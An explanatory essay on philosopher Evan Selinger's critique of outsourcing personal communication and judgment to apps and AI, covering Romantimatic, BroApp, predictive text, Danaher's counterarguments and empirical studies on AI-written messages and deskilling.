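# Evan Selinger on outsourcing thought and communication to apps and AI

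## What Selinger means by outsourcing

Evan Selinger is a philosopher of technology at the Rochester Institute of Technology. Since the early 2010s he has written about how people are affected when they let software take over small daily tasks such as remembering a birthday, finding the way across town or answering a text. He argues that some of this work loses its point when a device does it. Nobody is worse off because a machine multiplied two numbers, but if a machine composes and sends the message telling someone that you miss them, Selinger thinks the message has lost much of what made it worth receiving, even if every word is true.

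RIT's profile of Selinger lists his main subjects as privacy and ethics, including the ethics of AI, on which he teaches a graduate course. According to the New Lines Institute's biography, he has three books with Cambridge University Press and is a contributing writer at The Boston Globe. He developed his view of outsourcing first in short journalistic essays about particular apps, and only later in a book, with a co-author.

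### Thinking tasks and feeling tasks

A company outsources when it pays another firm to do part of its work. Selinger applies the word to private life, where it means relying on another person or a device to do work you would otherwise do yourself. A secretary who picks out your anniversary present is one example, but Selinger mostly writes about phones. He told John Danaher, an academic who interviewed him for a podcast, that he likes the word's economic connotations. Danaher then examined his arguments in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing* (2016), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions.

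Danaher distinguishes cognitive outsourcing from affective outsourcing. Cognitive outsourcing hands over a thinking task, as when someone uses a calculator for a sum she could have done in her head. Affective outsourcing hands over a task that expresses feeling. His example is an app that texts "I love you" to a partner at set or random times. Romantimatic and BroApp, both on the market in 2014, offered versions of this. Hardly anyone objects to cognitive outsourcing any more. People stopped memorizing phone numbers years ago and care only that the device gets the number right. Selinger thinks this way of thinking misleads them into treating software that helps with personal messages like calculators and spell checkers, even though relationships are different from sums.

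L. M. Sacasas, who has followed Selinger's work on his blog The Frailest Thing, argues in *Troubles We Must Not Refuse* that the end is a loving relationship, and that attending to the other person is part of such a relationship. Designers of such apps, he says, treat the end as getting a message delivered and assume that one means is as good as another, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the message. In another post, Sacasas compares the app's user to someone who pays a stand-in to do acts of charity. The poor are still fed, but the person who paid has missed part of what makes charity a virtue.

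The line between thinking and feeling is only a rough guide to which tasks are a problem to outsource, though. Danaher points out that when friends split a restaurant bill, all the value is in getting the right result. He doesn't believe the same of political debate, which is clearly also a cognitive task, but one where he wants citizens to deliberate consciously and for themselves. So we need to ask of any task how much of its value lies in a person doing it.

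### Borgmann's devices and focal practices

The writer David Berreby raised a version of that problem when he interviewed Selinger for Big Think in *Why Your Devices Shouldn't Do the Work of Being You*. He asked what principle people could use to tell helpful technologies from harmful ones. Selinger answered with two ideas from the philosopher Albert Borgmann.

The device paradigm is Borgmann's name for technology that delivers a good without requiring effort, skill or understanding. Selinger's example is his car, which he drives with no idea how it works. A focal practice is an absorbing, skilled activity whose value lies partly in doing it. Running can be one, if the runner leaves the headphones at home and pays attention to breath, posture and surroundings. Borgmann holds that people find real meaning in such activities, and that an environment full of devices gives them less and less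 reason to make the effort.

Ordering dinner through a delivery app is an everyday example of the device paradigm, in which a good arrives while the work behind it stays out of sight. Someone who orders a curry doesn't need to know anything about how it was cooked or delivered. Someone who cooks one has to choose the vegetables, taste the sauce and fix it if it is too thin. The first few attempts may well be worse than the restaurant's, but after some months the cook has gained a skill, preferences about spices and a few memorable evenings, as well as the food. Cooking has then become a focal practice.

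For a nurse coming off a night shift, cooking may be one more chore before bed, and having dinner delivered a relief. Borgmann allows for this. In *The Tools of Their Tools*, a 2014 essay in The New Atlantis, Selinger and Jathan Sadowski quote him on the difference between lifting "genuine burdens" and freeing people from "burdens that we should not want to be rid of". Sacasas reports that Borgmann also distinguished troubles such as cancer, which people must cope with but should abolish if they can, from troubles they should keep even if they could abolish them, because the joy of the activity depends on them. To apply either distinction, someone must first judge whether cooking matters in this life and on this evening, and the nurse and a keen cook will judge differently. Still, Borgmann gives Selinger a question to ask about any labor-saving app, which is whether the effort it removes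 was part of what made the activity good.

Berreby made the fair objection that automating the dull parts of life is supposed to leave more time for the absorbing parts, so the delivered curry might free an hour for running or conversation. Selinger replied that the promise defeats itself, because the products are advertised as giving people time to care about things but bring habits that make caring harder. He gave no evidence for this in the interview, but an anecdote in *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), his book with the legal scholar Brett Frischmann, fits the claim. Max Pfeiffer, a researcher at the University of Hanover, steered students through a park by sending electric current into a muscle that turns the leg, so that they did not have to find the way themselves. He hoped to free walkers from staring at maps on their phones, but he told Wired that most of his volunteers wanted to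 use the freedom to check email. His remark concerns a prototype, and people who order dinner may spend the hour better, but it does show that people may not use the attention they save as the designer hoped.

### The essays and the tools they discuss

Selinger raised an early version of the theme in September 2012, when he asked in The Huffington Post whether outsourcing morality to technology would diminish our humanity. The best-known pieces came in 2014. The Atlantic published "The Outsourced Lover", about Romantimatic, on Valentine's Day. Wired published "Today's Apps Are Turning Us Into Sociopaths", about BroApp, on February 26, though Danaher suspects an editor wrote the headline. CNN published "Don't Outsource Your Dating Life" the same year. A BBC essay of January 2015 discussed software that suggests words. Selinger linked the essay to the Wired piece and its warning that automation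 "can stop us thinking", in a passage that the blog The Dish quoted in *Clicking Our Way To Cliché* (2015).

In December 2016 he and Frischmann wrote in The Guardian about leaving critical thinking to computers, and their book came out in the spring of 2018. Since 2023 he has written about chatbots in Slate, The Boston Globe and elsewhere. RIT's list of these essays runs to January 2026.

In 2014, Selinger and Sadowski described the early steps in the software's development. Spell checkers marked mistakes for the writer to correct, and autocorrect later made the corrections itself, often unnoticed. Predictive text then offered words the writer had not yet thought of, and Apple promised a keyboard that would adjust its tone for a boss or a best friend. They saw a further step in a Google patent application for software that would recommend complete replies on social media.

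Predictive text and generative AI both produce words by estimating what is likely to come next. A phone's keyboard uses a statistical model trained on a large amount of writing. When someone types "on my", the model rates "way" as a likely next word, and the keyboard suggests it. The keyboard also learns from its owner's earlier messages, so it starts to suggest phrases the owner often uses. ChatGPT and similar systems use a far larger model, which takes in the user's request, rates the possible next words or pieces of words, adds one to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then train it further on examples and scored answers so that it responds to a request instead of just continuing it. The keyboard suggests a word or two and waits for the user, while a chatbot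 can write a whole letter and an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, can also send it.

### What the book adds

The essays are mostly about what one app does to one relationship. Frischmann and Selinger also examine what happens to people who live among thousands of such conveniences. They use the term techno-social engineering for the process by which technologies and social forces together shape how people think, perceive and act.

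They begin by listing six effects that outsourcing tends to have on a person, which the delivered curry illustrates at low stakes. A person who orders it makes less effort and has less control over what happens. She deserves less blame if the sauce is bad and less credit if it is good. She knows less about what is in the meal and feels less involved in it. If she orders every night, she comes to depend on the app and may lose the ability to cook or never gain it, which is known as deskilling.

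A bad trade over one dinner would hardly matter. The authors worry about the combined effect of many such trades, which they compare to the tragedy of the commons, Garrett Hardin's story of herders who share a pasture. Each herder gains by adding another sheep and bears only a fraction of the harm, so they all add sheep until the grass is gone. Similarly, each decision to let a device handle something can be sensible by itself, but together these decisions leave people more passive and predictable than they meant to become. The authors acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because with technology it is often unclear whether companies impose the change or users bring it on themselves: "We both herd ourselves and get herded by others."

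Frischmann and Selinger's most detailed example is a fitness tracker. In 2016 the press reported that Oral Roberts University required students to buy and wear Fitbits for physical education, with the tracked activity counting for up to 20 percent of the grade. Defenders pointed out that students had always reported their exercise, only on paper. Frischmann and Selinger think paper was different because a student keeping a journal has to stop and think about what she did. She must decide whether to record 21 minutes of jogging as 21, 20 or, dishonestly, 30, and how she wants her teacher to see her. The tracker is more accurate, but it removes those decisions. Frischmann and Selinger value the practice in judgment more than the added accuracy.

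Frischmann and Selinger also suspect that students who wear a tracker for a grade will put up with more surveillance later on. This starts to resemble a slippery slope argument, a kind the economist Richard Thaler has dismissed as "slope-mongering", asking critics to evaluate each proposal on its merits. Frischmann and Selinger answer that such an argument is respectable if the person making it identifies the mechanism that leads from one step to the next and explains why it deserves attention. For example, they believe that drivers got used to satellite navigation constantly tracking their location, which made it much easier to sell them apps that show their location to friends. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody can test it by rerunning history without car navigation, and they say only that it is likely. They are even more cautious about the Fitbits, and concede that their hypothesis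 "requires empirical testing".

### What Selinger accepts

Selinger accepts some outsourcing. He and Frischmann describe techno-social engineering as a constant of human history, and they call it rational to outsource to save time. Some tools extend what a person can do. A blind person who has mastered a cane feels the street through it as if it were part of the body, and Selinger and Frischmann see nothing alienating in that. They don't reject fitness trackers either. They suggest that Oral Roberts University keep the devices and have students write about the data in a journal, which would give the university accurate numbers and prompt the students to think about them.

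He makes a similar concession in the essay on dating. In a passage that Danaher quotes, he writes that a calendar not only saves people from memorizing dates but also helps them organize busy lives and meet their obligations to others. A reminder to call home can help someone who cares but is forgetful. But Selinger adds that a person who thinks of a lover only when prompted by a phone may not be very interested in the lover.

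## Messages sent on someone's behalf

The programmer Greg Knauss made Romantimatic, a two-dollar iPhone app that reminded people like him a couple of times a week to text their partners. He needed the reminders himself and didn't think this reflected badly on his marriage. Knauss (2014) explains on his blog that he would sit down at the keyboard, lose track of time, and find that another day had passed without his telling his wife how wonderful he thinks she is. The app offered a couple of dozen editable preset messages, including "I love you" in High Elven. It didn't send them automatically; after a reminder, users opened the app and either sent the message or snoozed the alert, according to one user's account, Macdrifter's *Romantimatic Affection and Intentions* (2014).

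In *The Outsourced Lover*, Selinger (2014) wrote of "digital ventriloquism" and emphasized the app's only "pro-tip", which suggested that users might not want to tell their partners about the reminders. Knauss replied to his critics that people put anniversaries on a calendar because they want to remember them. When they called the app a crutch, he agreed, saying that crutches are very useful to someone who can't walk well and don't make the walking insincere. He was less patient with Selinger's essay. In a passage that Burrage quotes in *How Romantimatic*, he called it "high-minded arm-chair psychology" and complained that it compared his users to people who need reminding not to harm animals.

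BroApp sent a man's girlfriend scheduled daily texts, according to the Wired essay excerpted in First Things' *Outsourcing Romance*. It started with a stock of 12 messages and used a rating system to keep any one from coming up too often. It also turned itself off in "no bro zones", such as the girlfriend's home, so that she wouldn't get a text from the man sitting next to her. Selinger acknowledged that BroApp might be a parody, but he interviewed its makers because he thought many people shared the assumptions behind it, such as that it is irrational to refuse a cheap tool that makes loving someone less work. The makers told him that technological change is "past the point where it's possible for us to reject it", as quoted in The Frailest Thing.

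Few people bought Romantimatic. Knauss (2017) reports that Apple paid him $134 for his share of the 2016 sales, before he subtracted a $99 fee. But Selinger had suggested the app might be a small sign of "more ambitious digital outsourcing to come", and he was right. Scientific American describes "wingman" apps such as Rizz and YourMove AI, which suggest replies when a user uploads a screenshot of a date's message. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, studied online discussion from 2023 to 2026 about using AI to write to partners and interpret their replies. They call the result a "covert triad", a relationship that feels as if it involves two people while a third party does some of the work.

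### Who is responsible for the message

In his CNN essay on dating assistants, Selinger takes on people who think that we overrate doing things ourselves because we don't know what our time is worth. He replies that putting a value on time is harder than they suppose, partly because handing over a task can affect responsibility. Danaher's post on Philosophical Disquisitions turns this into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

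1. Taking responsibility for certain outcomes is an important virtue.
2. To take responsibility for an outcome, a person must cause it, know what it involves and will it.
3. Relying on outsourcing apps undermines at least one of these conditions.
4. So relying on such apps undermines responsibility, and an important virtue with it.

Danaher has some sympathy for this argument, but he thinks the claim about apps depends on how each app works. Someone who uses an app to carry out her intention to cheer up her partner is still connected closely enough to the result to take responsibility for it. The app may even increase her responsibility by making her better able to do what she intends. This seems right about Romantimatic, whose users saw each message and decided whether to send it.

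The objection gets stronger the more the software does by itself. Danaher thinks it could succeed if an app writes and sends things well outside what its user wants or intends. The user may not know what the app wrote. She might still deserve blame for turning it on, much as an owner does for letting a dog loose, but it is hard to see how she could take credit for a kind phrase she has never read.

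### Whether the message deceives

In the Wired essay, Selinger objects that BroApp enters situations in which people have committed themselves to honesty and treats that commitment as irrelevant or as an obstacle. He had a similar worry about a service whose robot turned an emailed text into a handwritten thank-you note. In an interview with Solman (2015), in *Will the new killer 'butler app' kill our ability to fend for ourselves?*, he asked whether people lose the personal connection when they disguise a machine's work as a personal touch. Danaher's version of the argument is short:

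1. It is bad to deceive people in close relationships.
2. Automated messaging encourages people to do so.
3. So automated messaging is bad.

In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher considers the deception objection relatively weak. He argues that white lies sometimes help a relationship. Deceiving someone also usually means intending to mislead them, and a person who schedules a message need not intend that. He imagines asking his phone on Monday to send his partner affectionate texts at three random times during the week. If he means the messages, he doesn't see why they should count as deceptive.

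He treats BroApp as an exception, and the "no bro zones" support this, since their only purpose is to stop the girlfriend from finding out. But his own example is less innocent than he makes it sound, because the random timing is misleading. An "I love you" scheduled on Monday is still true on Thursday, but a partner who gets it at 3:10 that afternoon will probably assume that something made the sender think of her just then. Texts at random times also look more spontaneous than texts that arrive every day at noon. The sender could avoid misleading her by mentioning the arrangement, though the texts might then please her less.

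### Whether anyone was paying attention

Danaher drew the third argument from his interview with Selinger:

1. Some messages get their real value from being an immediate, conscious and deliberate expression of feeling.
2. Automated messages, by their nature, are not that.
3. So automated messaging undermines the real value of those messages.

Selinger told Big Think that "effort is the currency of care". By effort he meant "a deliberate focussed presence", and he thought people who give it up put less care into a relationship.

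Danaher finds this objection the strongest of the three and calls it as close to an in-principle one as we are likely to get. His reason is that the apps exist to relieve the sender of some of the attention a message requires, so a better design can't remove the problem. The argument about responsibility, by contrast, fails if the user stays in charge, and the argument about deception fails if she is honest.

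It still covers only some messages. If Danaher's partner asks him to text when he arrives after a long journey, she wants to know that he is safe, and she could learn that from an automatic message. "I love you" is a harder case, because the importance of timing varies. If she has just said it face to face, a text sent hours later may not be an adequate reply, but on other days the message's sincerity and its effect on her may matter more than when it arrives. Danaher suggests that people who use an assistant for such messages should still write some of them themselves.

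Danaher also points out that people automate themselves. Someone whose partner says "I love you" may say it back without thinking, and if the value lies in conscious attention, that reply is no better than one from an app. He considers three responses. A critic could say that a person's habits are more her own than a company's software is, but many habits also come from outside, such as automatic deference in hierarchical societies. The critic could instead favor habit because it has deeper biological and cultural roots, but that won't satisfy anyone who wants a reason. Or the critic could admit that thoughtless endearments are a problem whether a person or an app produces them. If Selinger admitted this, he would have to give up the idea that software is uniquely bad, but he could still object that it makes thoughtlessness easier.

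The first premise of Danaher's reconstruction requires immediacy, though, while Selinger's slogan requires effort. Someone who spends Sunday evening writing a letter may not be thinking of her friend when he opens it on Wednesday, and nobody objects to letters for that reason. So the argument is more convincing if it requires the sender to have paid attention at some point, not necessarily when the message arrives.

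### One text sent in three ways

Suppose Tom's father is in the hospital, and at noon on Wednesday Tom gets a text from his girlfriend, Maya, that reads "thinking of you".

In the simplest case, she has just written and sent the message. She is responsible for it, and what it says is true. The attention objection applies only if she gives the message little thought, for example by sending the same three words every day at noon while reading her email.

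Now suppose she wrote the text on Sunday and scheduled it for noon on Wednesday. She is still responsible for it, because she chose the words and the time. It is less clear whether she deceives Tom, because "thinking of you" describes what she is doing at the moment, and when the text arrives she may be thinking about a budget. Tom won't be misled if he knows that she schedules texts. If she hides it, he may be, but only about the timing. She did give him some attention on Sunday. She may have picked that time because the surgeon was due to call then and she would be stuck in a meeting, in which case the text took more thought than many spontaneous ones. Danaher's premise about immediacy is a reason to object to this message, but Selinger's line about effort hardly is.

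In the last case, an app detects "hospital" in an earlier message and writes and sends a text, and Maya learns of it when Tom thanks her. All three objections apply. She turned the app on, but she didn't choose the words or the moment. Tom wrongly believes that she was thinking of him. Telling him about the app would remove the deception, but she still wouldn't have written the text or paid him any attention.

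### How recipients react

Tom might be happy with any of these texts if he never learns where they came from. In an early experiment, conversation partners reacted well to suggested wording. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had 219 pairs of paid online participants discuss a policy issue by text. They randomly gave one, both or neither of each pair access to Google's smart replies, short ready-made answers that users can send with a tap. People who had the replies used them for about 14 percent of their messages. By comparing partners who had access with partners who didn't, the researchers estimated that a ten-percentage-point increase in a partner's share of smart replies raised the other person's rating of that partner by about 1.6 points on a questionnaire about cooperation and 2.2 points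 on one about warmth, although both estimates are imprecise.

By contrast, the more participants believed that their partner was using smart replies, the less cooperative and warm they found the partner, regardless of whether the partner was actually using them. Their guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (r = 0.22). Because suspicion wasn't assigned at random, participants may have been quicker to suspect partners they disliked.

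In a second experiment with 291 pairs, Hohenstein and colleagues varied the emotional tone of the suggestions. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive ones, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.35). The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers excluded the suggested messages, so those messages accounted for most of it. The participants were strangers discussing policy, with no reason to expect devotion from each other. Even so, the first experiment poses a problem for judging such tools by how recipients feel, because partners liked each other more for words that software had supplied. Selinger's complaint doesn't depend on recipients' feelings and would apply even if Tom were delighted.

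The same year, Liu, Kang and Wei (2023) studied friendships in *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance*. They expected people to see less effort in a friend's message if AI had helped with it, and then to be less satisfied with the friendship and less certain about it. They also compared help from AI with help from another person and found no significant difference in perceived effort, satisfaction, uncertainty or how appropriate the behavior seemed, according to Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023). That doesn't prove the two are equivalent, but it suggests that any trouble may lie in getting help at all rather than in getting it from a machine.

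A later experiment supports this. Dorigoni and Giardino (2025), in *The illusion of empathy*, showed 120 people a warm note that a woman called Roberta had sent with flowers to her friend Anna, who was in the hospital either to have a baby or because she was terminally ill. The participants rated the note, learned who had written it, and rated it again. Each of the three possible authors went to 40 people. Average ratings of authenticity, on a scale from 1 to 5, changed as follows:

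| Author of the note | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Roberta herself | 3.83 | 4.35 |
| ChatGPT, at Roberta's request | 3.78 | 2.08 |
| The florist, at Roberta's request | 3.80 | 2.15 |

Dorigoni and Giardino emphasize that ChatGPT caused the steepest decline, but the decline for the florist was almost as large, and the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of respect also fell, by 1.0 point for ChatGPT and 0.75 for the florist. The design probably exaggerates the changes, since asking people to rate a note again right after telling them who wrote it invites them to change their minds. It also measures what outsiders think of Roberta's note, and Anna might react differently.

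The largest of these projects, which Claessens, Veitch and Everett published in 2025, also asked outsiders. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes its six studies with 3,935 British participants. Across a wide range of tasks, participants thought worse of someone who used AI, especially for personal tasks such as writing love letters and wedding vows. They judged the person less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. This held even when the user was open about the AI and gave good reasons for using it, so participants were not reacting only to deceit. They inferred that someone who makes less effort cares less, which is close to Selinger's view. Knauss would say that this inference was wrong in his case. Recipients can still be upset. Collins, in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, mentions a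 newlywed who wrote on Reddit that she was deeply hurt to discover that ChatGPT had written her partner's vows.

Recipients can't reliably tell from a message how much effort went into it. In one of the experiments in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants rated AI responses as slightly more effortful than human ones, and the more effort they saw in a response, the more they felt heard. If effort means a person's focused presence, the AI responses involved none. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 people take part in text conversations designed to bring strangers closer together. AI partners created more closeness than human ones, but only when the researchers labelled them as human. Neither experiment involved messages sent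 in a friend's name, but both show that a reader's sense of being cared for can be a poor guide to what the writer did.

So the experiments mostly measure pleasure or displeasure, whereas the harm Selinger describes is that the sender cares less. Some researchers have studied the senders. *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous*, their article for PsyPost, reports a negative psychological effect on people who let generative AI ghostwrite their heartfelt messages. But a sender can feel bad about a message and still care as much as ever. To test whether the tools reduce care, researchers would have to follow couples for months, assign some of them to use an app like Maya's, and check whether those partners still remembered details such as when a surgeon was going to call.

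## Suggested words, delegated judgment and the loss of skill

When Apple was about to bring predictive text to the iPhone, Selinger told Big Think that the feature horrified him, even though it leaves the user in control of the message. Maya can ignore every suggested word and still has to press send, whereas an app that texts Tom without her knowledge gives her no say in the message.

### How a suggestion becomes a nudge

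A keyboard trained on a writer's habits suggests a phrase she might well have used. It may not be quite what she wanted to say, but it is good enough, and she can accept it with one tap. To say something else, she has to overcome inertia, find better words and type them out, so she will often settle for the suggestion. Selinger therefore calls it both a prediction and a nudge. The suggestions reflect only what is predictable about her, so the more she accepts them, the more she becomes what he calls a "facsimile" of herself.

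Berreby pointed out that anyone who dislikes predictive text can turn it off. Selinger replied that people find it hard to refuse something that seems convenient and harmless. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin 2026), which reports an experiment on programming, incidentally gives him some support. In the first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After more explicit instructions, about 25 percent still did. The participants were paid online workers with an obvious reason to finish quickly, so they may have been more tempted than someone texting a friend.

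Relying on suggested words could make a person worse at writing, make her messages more repetitive, or lead her to stop deciding what to say and so mean less by it. Selinger doesn't claim that she loses linguistic ability. In the 2015 essay quoted by The Dish, he says that the fear that texting shorthand would damage people's language proved unfounded, and that predictive text "won't make our abilities atrophy" either. He and Sadowski admit in The New Atlantis that years of spell check and autocorrect have made them worse at spelling by hand, but they offer this as an anecdote and think bad spelling matters much less than what comes next.

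He does assert the other two losses. An ordinary cliché such as "How are you?" is shared by everyone, but a keyboard trained on one person's messages gives her personal clichés, phrases that were apt once and that it keeps suggesting because she has used them often. He also thinks that communication becomes less intentional, though he limits the warning to people who overuse a very good version of the software. Variety and intention don't always go together. Someone may open every message with "hey" and mean it each time, while someone who taps at random among three suggested greetings varies her messages without intending any of them.

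### A changed text or a changed person

Suppose Ben opens 60 percent of his messages with "hey" and the rest with something he makes up, such as a joke about last night's game. His keyboard now suggests "hey" every time. Half the time he taps it without thinking, and the other half he ignores the suggestion and writes as he always has. Out of 100 messages, 50 now begin with "hey" because he tapped it and another 30 out of habit, for a total of 80 percent.

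If Ben's own habit has changed, so that he would now choose "hey" 80 percent of the time without help, the share rises to 90 percent (50 plus 40) in the next round, and the jokes gradually disappear. If his habit is still 60 percent, the share stays at 80 percent for as long as he uses the keyboard.

After the first round, his friends see the same 80 percent in either case. Ben has to turn the suggestions off to find out which it is. If he goes back to 60 percent, the keyboard changed only his texts, but if he stays at 80, it changed him as well. Selinger's worry about becoming a facsimile is most serious in the second case, but his complaint about intention applies to both, because Ben sends half of his greetings without thinking.

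### What happens to the writing

*Predictive text encourages predictable writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) reports an early test with phone-style keyboards. Each of the 109 participants captioned 12 images, while the keyboard showed suggestions always, never, or only when it rated a word as likely enough. According to the slides for Arnold's talk *Predictive Text Biases Writers*, captions averaged 14.6 words without suggestions and 13.9 with constant suggestions. The number of words the system would not have predicted fell from 6.7 to 5.6, and the share of predictable words rose from 55 to 61 percent.

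Part of the explanation is that the keyboard sometimes suggested the word after the next one. A writer about to type "red bus" would see "bus" and could leave out "red". Arnold found at least one such shortcut in 69 percent of the captions, and "red" and "white" were among the words that could most often be skipped this way, which is why Harvard SEAS's *predictive text systems change what we write* describes the captions as literally less colorful.

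The same people wrote less predictably when the suggestions were off, so the suggestions seem to have changed the text more than the writer, although 12 captions are hardly enough to form a habit. Arnold's other experiments bear more directly on intention. When 20 students wrote restaurant reviews with a keyboard that previewed whole phrases, 24 percent of their successive taps on the same spot came less than 0.3 seconds apart. Arnold thinks the students probably tapped without looking, though they may have read the whole phrase first. In another experiment, with 38 people, he slanted the suggested phrases toward praise or complaint and found that the slant carried over into what the reviews said about the restaurants.

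Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, used a much stronger system, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which suggested up to ten words at a time. They had 60 people in India and 58 in the United States write about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and then draft an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly chose some participants to receive suggestions. In that group, the software supplied 53 percent of the characters in the Indians' texts and 42 percent in the Americans'.

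The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale up to 1. A simple classifier correctly identified the writer's country for 90.6 percent of texts written without suggestions and 83.5 percent of those written with them. For the emails alone, where writers had little reason to mention national dishes or holidays, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Indian participants who wrote about Diwali with suggestions tended to mention sweets and family gatherings and leave out the worship.

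Yet the variety of words within each Indian text rose to about the American level, so a person's vocabulary can become more varied while people's texts grow more alike. Selinger expected each writer to repeat herself, but these writers drifted toward a shared style. GPT-4o had none of their earlier messages to learn from, so the experiment doesn't test his idea of personalized clichés, though it does suggest that a general-purpose model brings back ordinary clichés. Agarwal and his colleagues didn't have anyone write unaided afterwards, so we don't know whether the participants themselves had changed.

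Software can also leave more decisions to the writer. Arnold and Kim (2025), in *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, describe an interface that highlights places in a document where an edit might help. They argue that such designs can encourage people to think about what they are writing.

### Handing over judgment

Selinger and Frischmann raised a similar worry about news in their 2016 article *Why it's dangerous to outsource our critical thinking to computers*. Misinformation had spread on Facebook during the American election campaign, and the company was developing software to rate how trustworthy an item was. Selinger and Frischmann argued that, at Facebook's scale, this would train users to hand their judgment over to a computer and leave them fewer occasions to practice reflective judgment, which the election had shown to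 be in short supply. They wanted the company to spend its money on media literacy. In a passage Sacasas quotes, they wrote that democracies need citizens who are not just well informed but capable of "thoughtful, independent judgment".

Their argument is strongest for a reader who used to check where a story came from and now just looks at the score. A reader who shared headlines without opening them has little judgment to delegate, and a low score might be the first thing that makes him hesitate. The form of the rating matters too. Carr, whose book Selinger and Sadowski were reviewing in The New Atlantis, points out that writers learned a little spelling from a spell checker's marks but learn nothing from autocorrect. Similarly, readers can learn something from a warning that a photograph comes from a different war, but not from a trust score of 34.

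People can lose moral skills too. On Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher reads Selinger as worried that outsourcing corrodes virtue. People are thoughtful or generous by acting that way, and doing so strengthens these virtues. If a service picks and sends flowers for your mother's birthday, she gets a generous present, but you haven't practiced noticing what she likes. *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025), from the University of Cape Town, gives the example of someone writing an angry message, who has to choose between hitting back, offering peace and demanding justice. A person who lets a chatbot write it may lose practice in empathy as well as in writing. In *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* (2024), Schuster and Lazar extend the concern to software that chooses what people pay attention to, though they allow that it could in principle make people better moral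 agents.

This treats two claims as one. The first is that the flowers weren't really an act of thoughtfulness on your part, which could be true even if you remain as thoughtful as ever. The second is a prediction that people who skip the practice will become less thoughtful. Danaher doubts that the prediction holds in general, because outsourcing some tasks could free people to practice virtues that matter more. Selinger also allows exceptions. According to The Frailest Thing, his essay on Romantimatic distinguished legitimate "social training wheels" from outsourcing moral and emotional responsibility.

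Training wheels are meant to come off once the rider can balance without them. The scientist David Krakauer, whom Danaher discusses, makes a similar point by comparing an abacus with a calculator. Skilled abacus users can do without the abacus because they have learned to picture it, but relying on a calculator doesn't make people better at arithmetic without one. By that standard, Romantimatic worked well as training wheels if its users kept remembering to text after they deleted it.

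### The case for thinking less

In 1911 Alfred North Whitehead rejected the common advice that people should always think about what they are doing. Civilization advances, he wrote, by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking. He compared thought to a cavalry charge, which needs fresh horses and should be saved for the decisive moment. Danaher uses this idea to defend AI assistants. He argues that because mental effort is limited, people should hand more trivial tasks to assistants and save their effort for important ones.

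Carr replies that the effort people save may not become available for other things. In the 1970s, psychologists discovered the generation effect, which is that people remember material better when they do more of the mental work of learning it themselves. Carr infers a corresponding "degeneration effect" when software does that work. His evidence includes a study in which Christof van Nimwegen and his colleagues gave people a version of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Some had software that showed which moves the rules allowed, and others did not. The people with this help were faster at first, but those without it later solved the puzzles with fewer wrong moves, and eight months afterwards they still remembered better how to do it.

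Carr also gives an example from outside the laboratory, a plane crash in February 2009. A turboprop approaching Buffalo came close to stalling, and the autopilot disconnected as designed. The captain pulled back on the yoke when he should have pushed it forward, and 50 people died. Carr thinks that pilots who spend flight after flight watching instruments lose the skills they need when the autopilot disconnects and they suddenly have to take over. But automation has tended to make flying safer, as Selinger and Sadowski concede, so passengers can benefit even if pilots lose skill.

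This is close to Danaher's objection. He accepts that people get worse at tasks they no longer do, but asks whether it matters. His bank's software now sorts his spending and suggests savings. He no longer keeps track in his head and has probably become worse at it, but he saves more money each month and never enjoyed the task. To make the loss of skill a general objection, Carr would have to show that it spreads beyond the outsourced task or damages something especially valuable. Carr has tried to do so by arguing that the internet already leaves people too distracted for deep thought. Danaher takes this seriously, but answers that assistants may also relieve people whose attention is taken up by a lack of money or time.

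He doesn't dismiss the critics just because Socrates made the same complaint about writing in Plato's *Phaedrus*. Writing turned out well because it opened up new kinds of thinking, but we know that only in hindsight. Whether AI will do the same depends on how people use it. His practical rule is to avoid an assistant when the task is valuable in itself, the decline is likely to be widespread and the practical benefit is small. That seems too permissive if all three conditions have to hold. Few people write more than one or two eulogies, so handing one over to an assistant would cause no widespread decline, yet many would think they ought to write it themselves.

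Sacasas's test handles the eulogy better. In The Frailest Thing's *Evaluating the Promise of Technological Outsourcing*, he asks what the displaced labor was for, and whether it is essential or only accidental to that goal. He adds that the labor may also have unintended effects. Finding your own way is accidental to getting across town, since satellite navigation will get you there, but it may be essential to knowing the town. Similarly, readers' own judgment is accidental if the goal of Facebook's ratings is to keep false stories from spreading, but essential if the goal is a public that can recognize them. The test doesn't settle which goal to choose, so people who disagree about an app may really disagree about what it is for.

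### What people can do without the tool

When someone is learning, the purpose of a task is often the work itself, and researchers can test what skill remains when they take the tool away. The best-known attempt is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), in which 54 people wrote essays in three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool, while scalp sensors recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. They were also worst at quoting from essays they had finished minutes before, but that doesn't show they had become worse writers, because people are unlikely to remember sentences they didn't write.

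A fourth session was closer to the case of turning off Ben's keyboard, because participants who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it. Kosmyna and her colleagues report that these participants' brain connectivity was still weaker. Only 18 people took part, including those who switched the other way, and the project's summary of *Your Brain on ChatGPT* calls the study preliminary.

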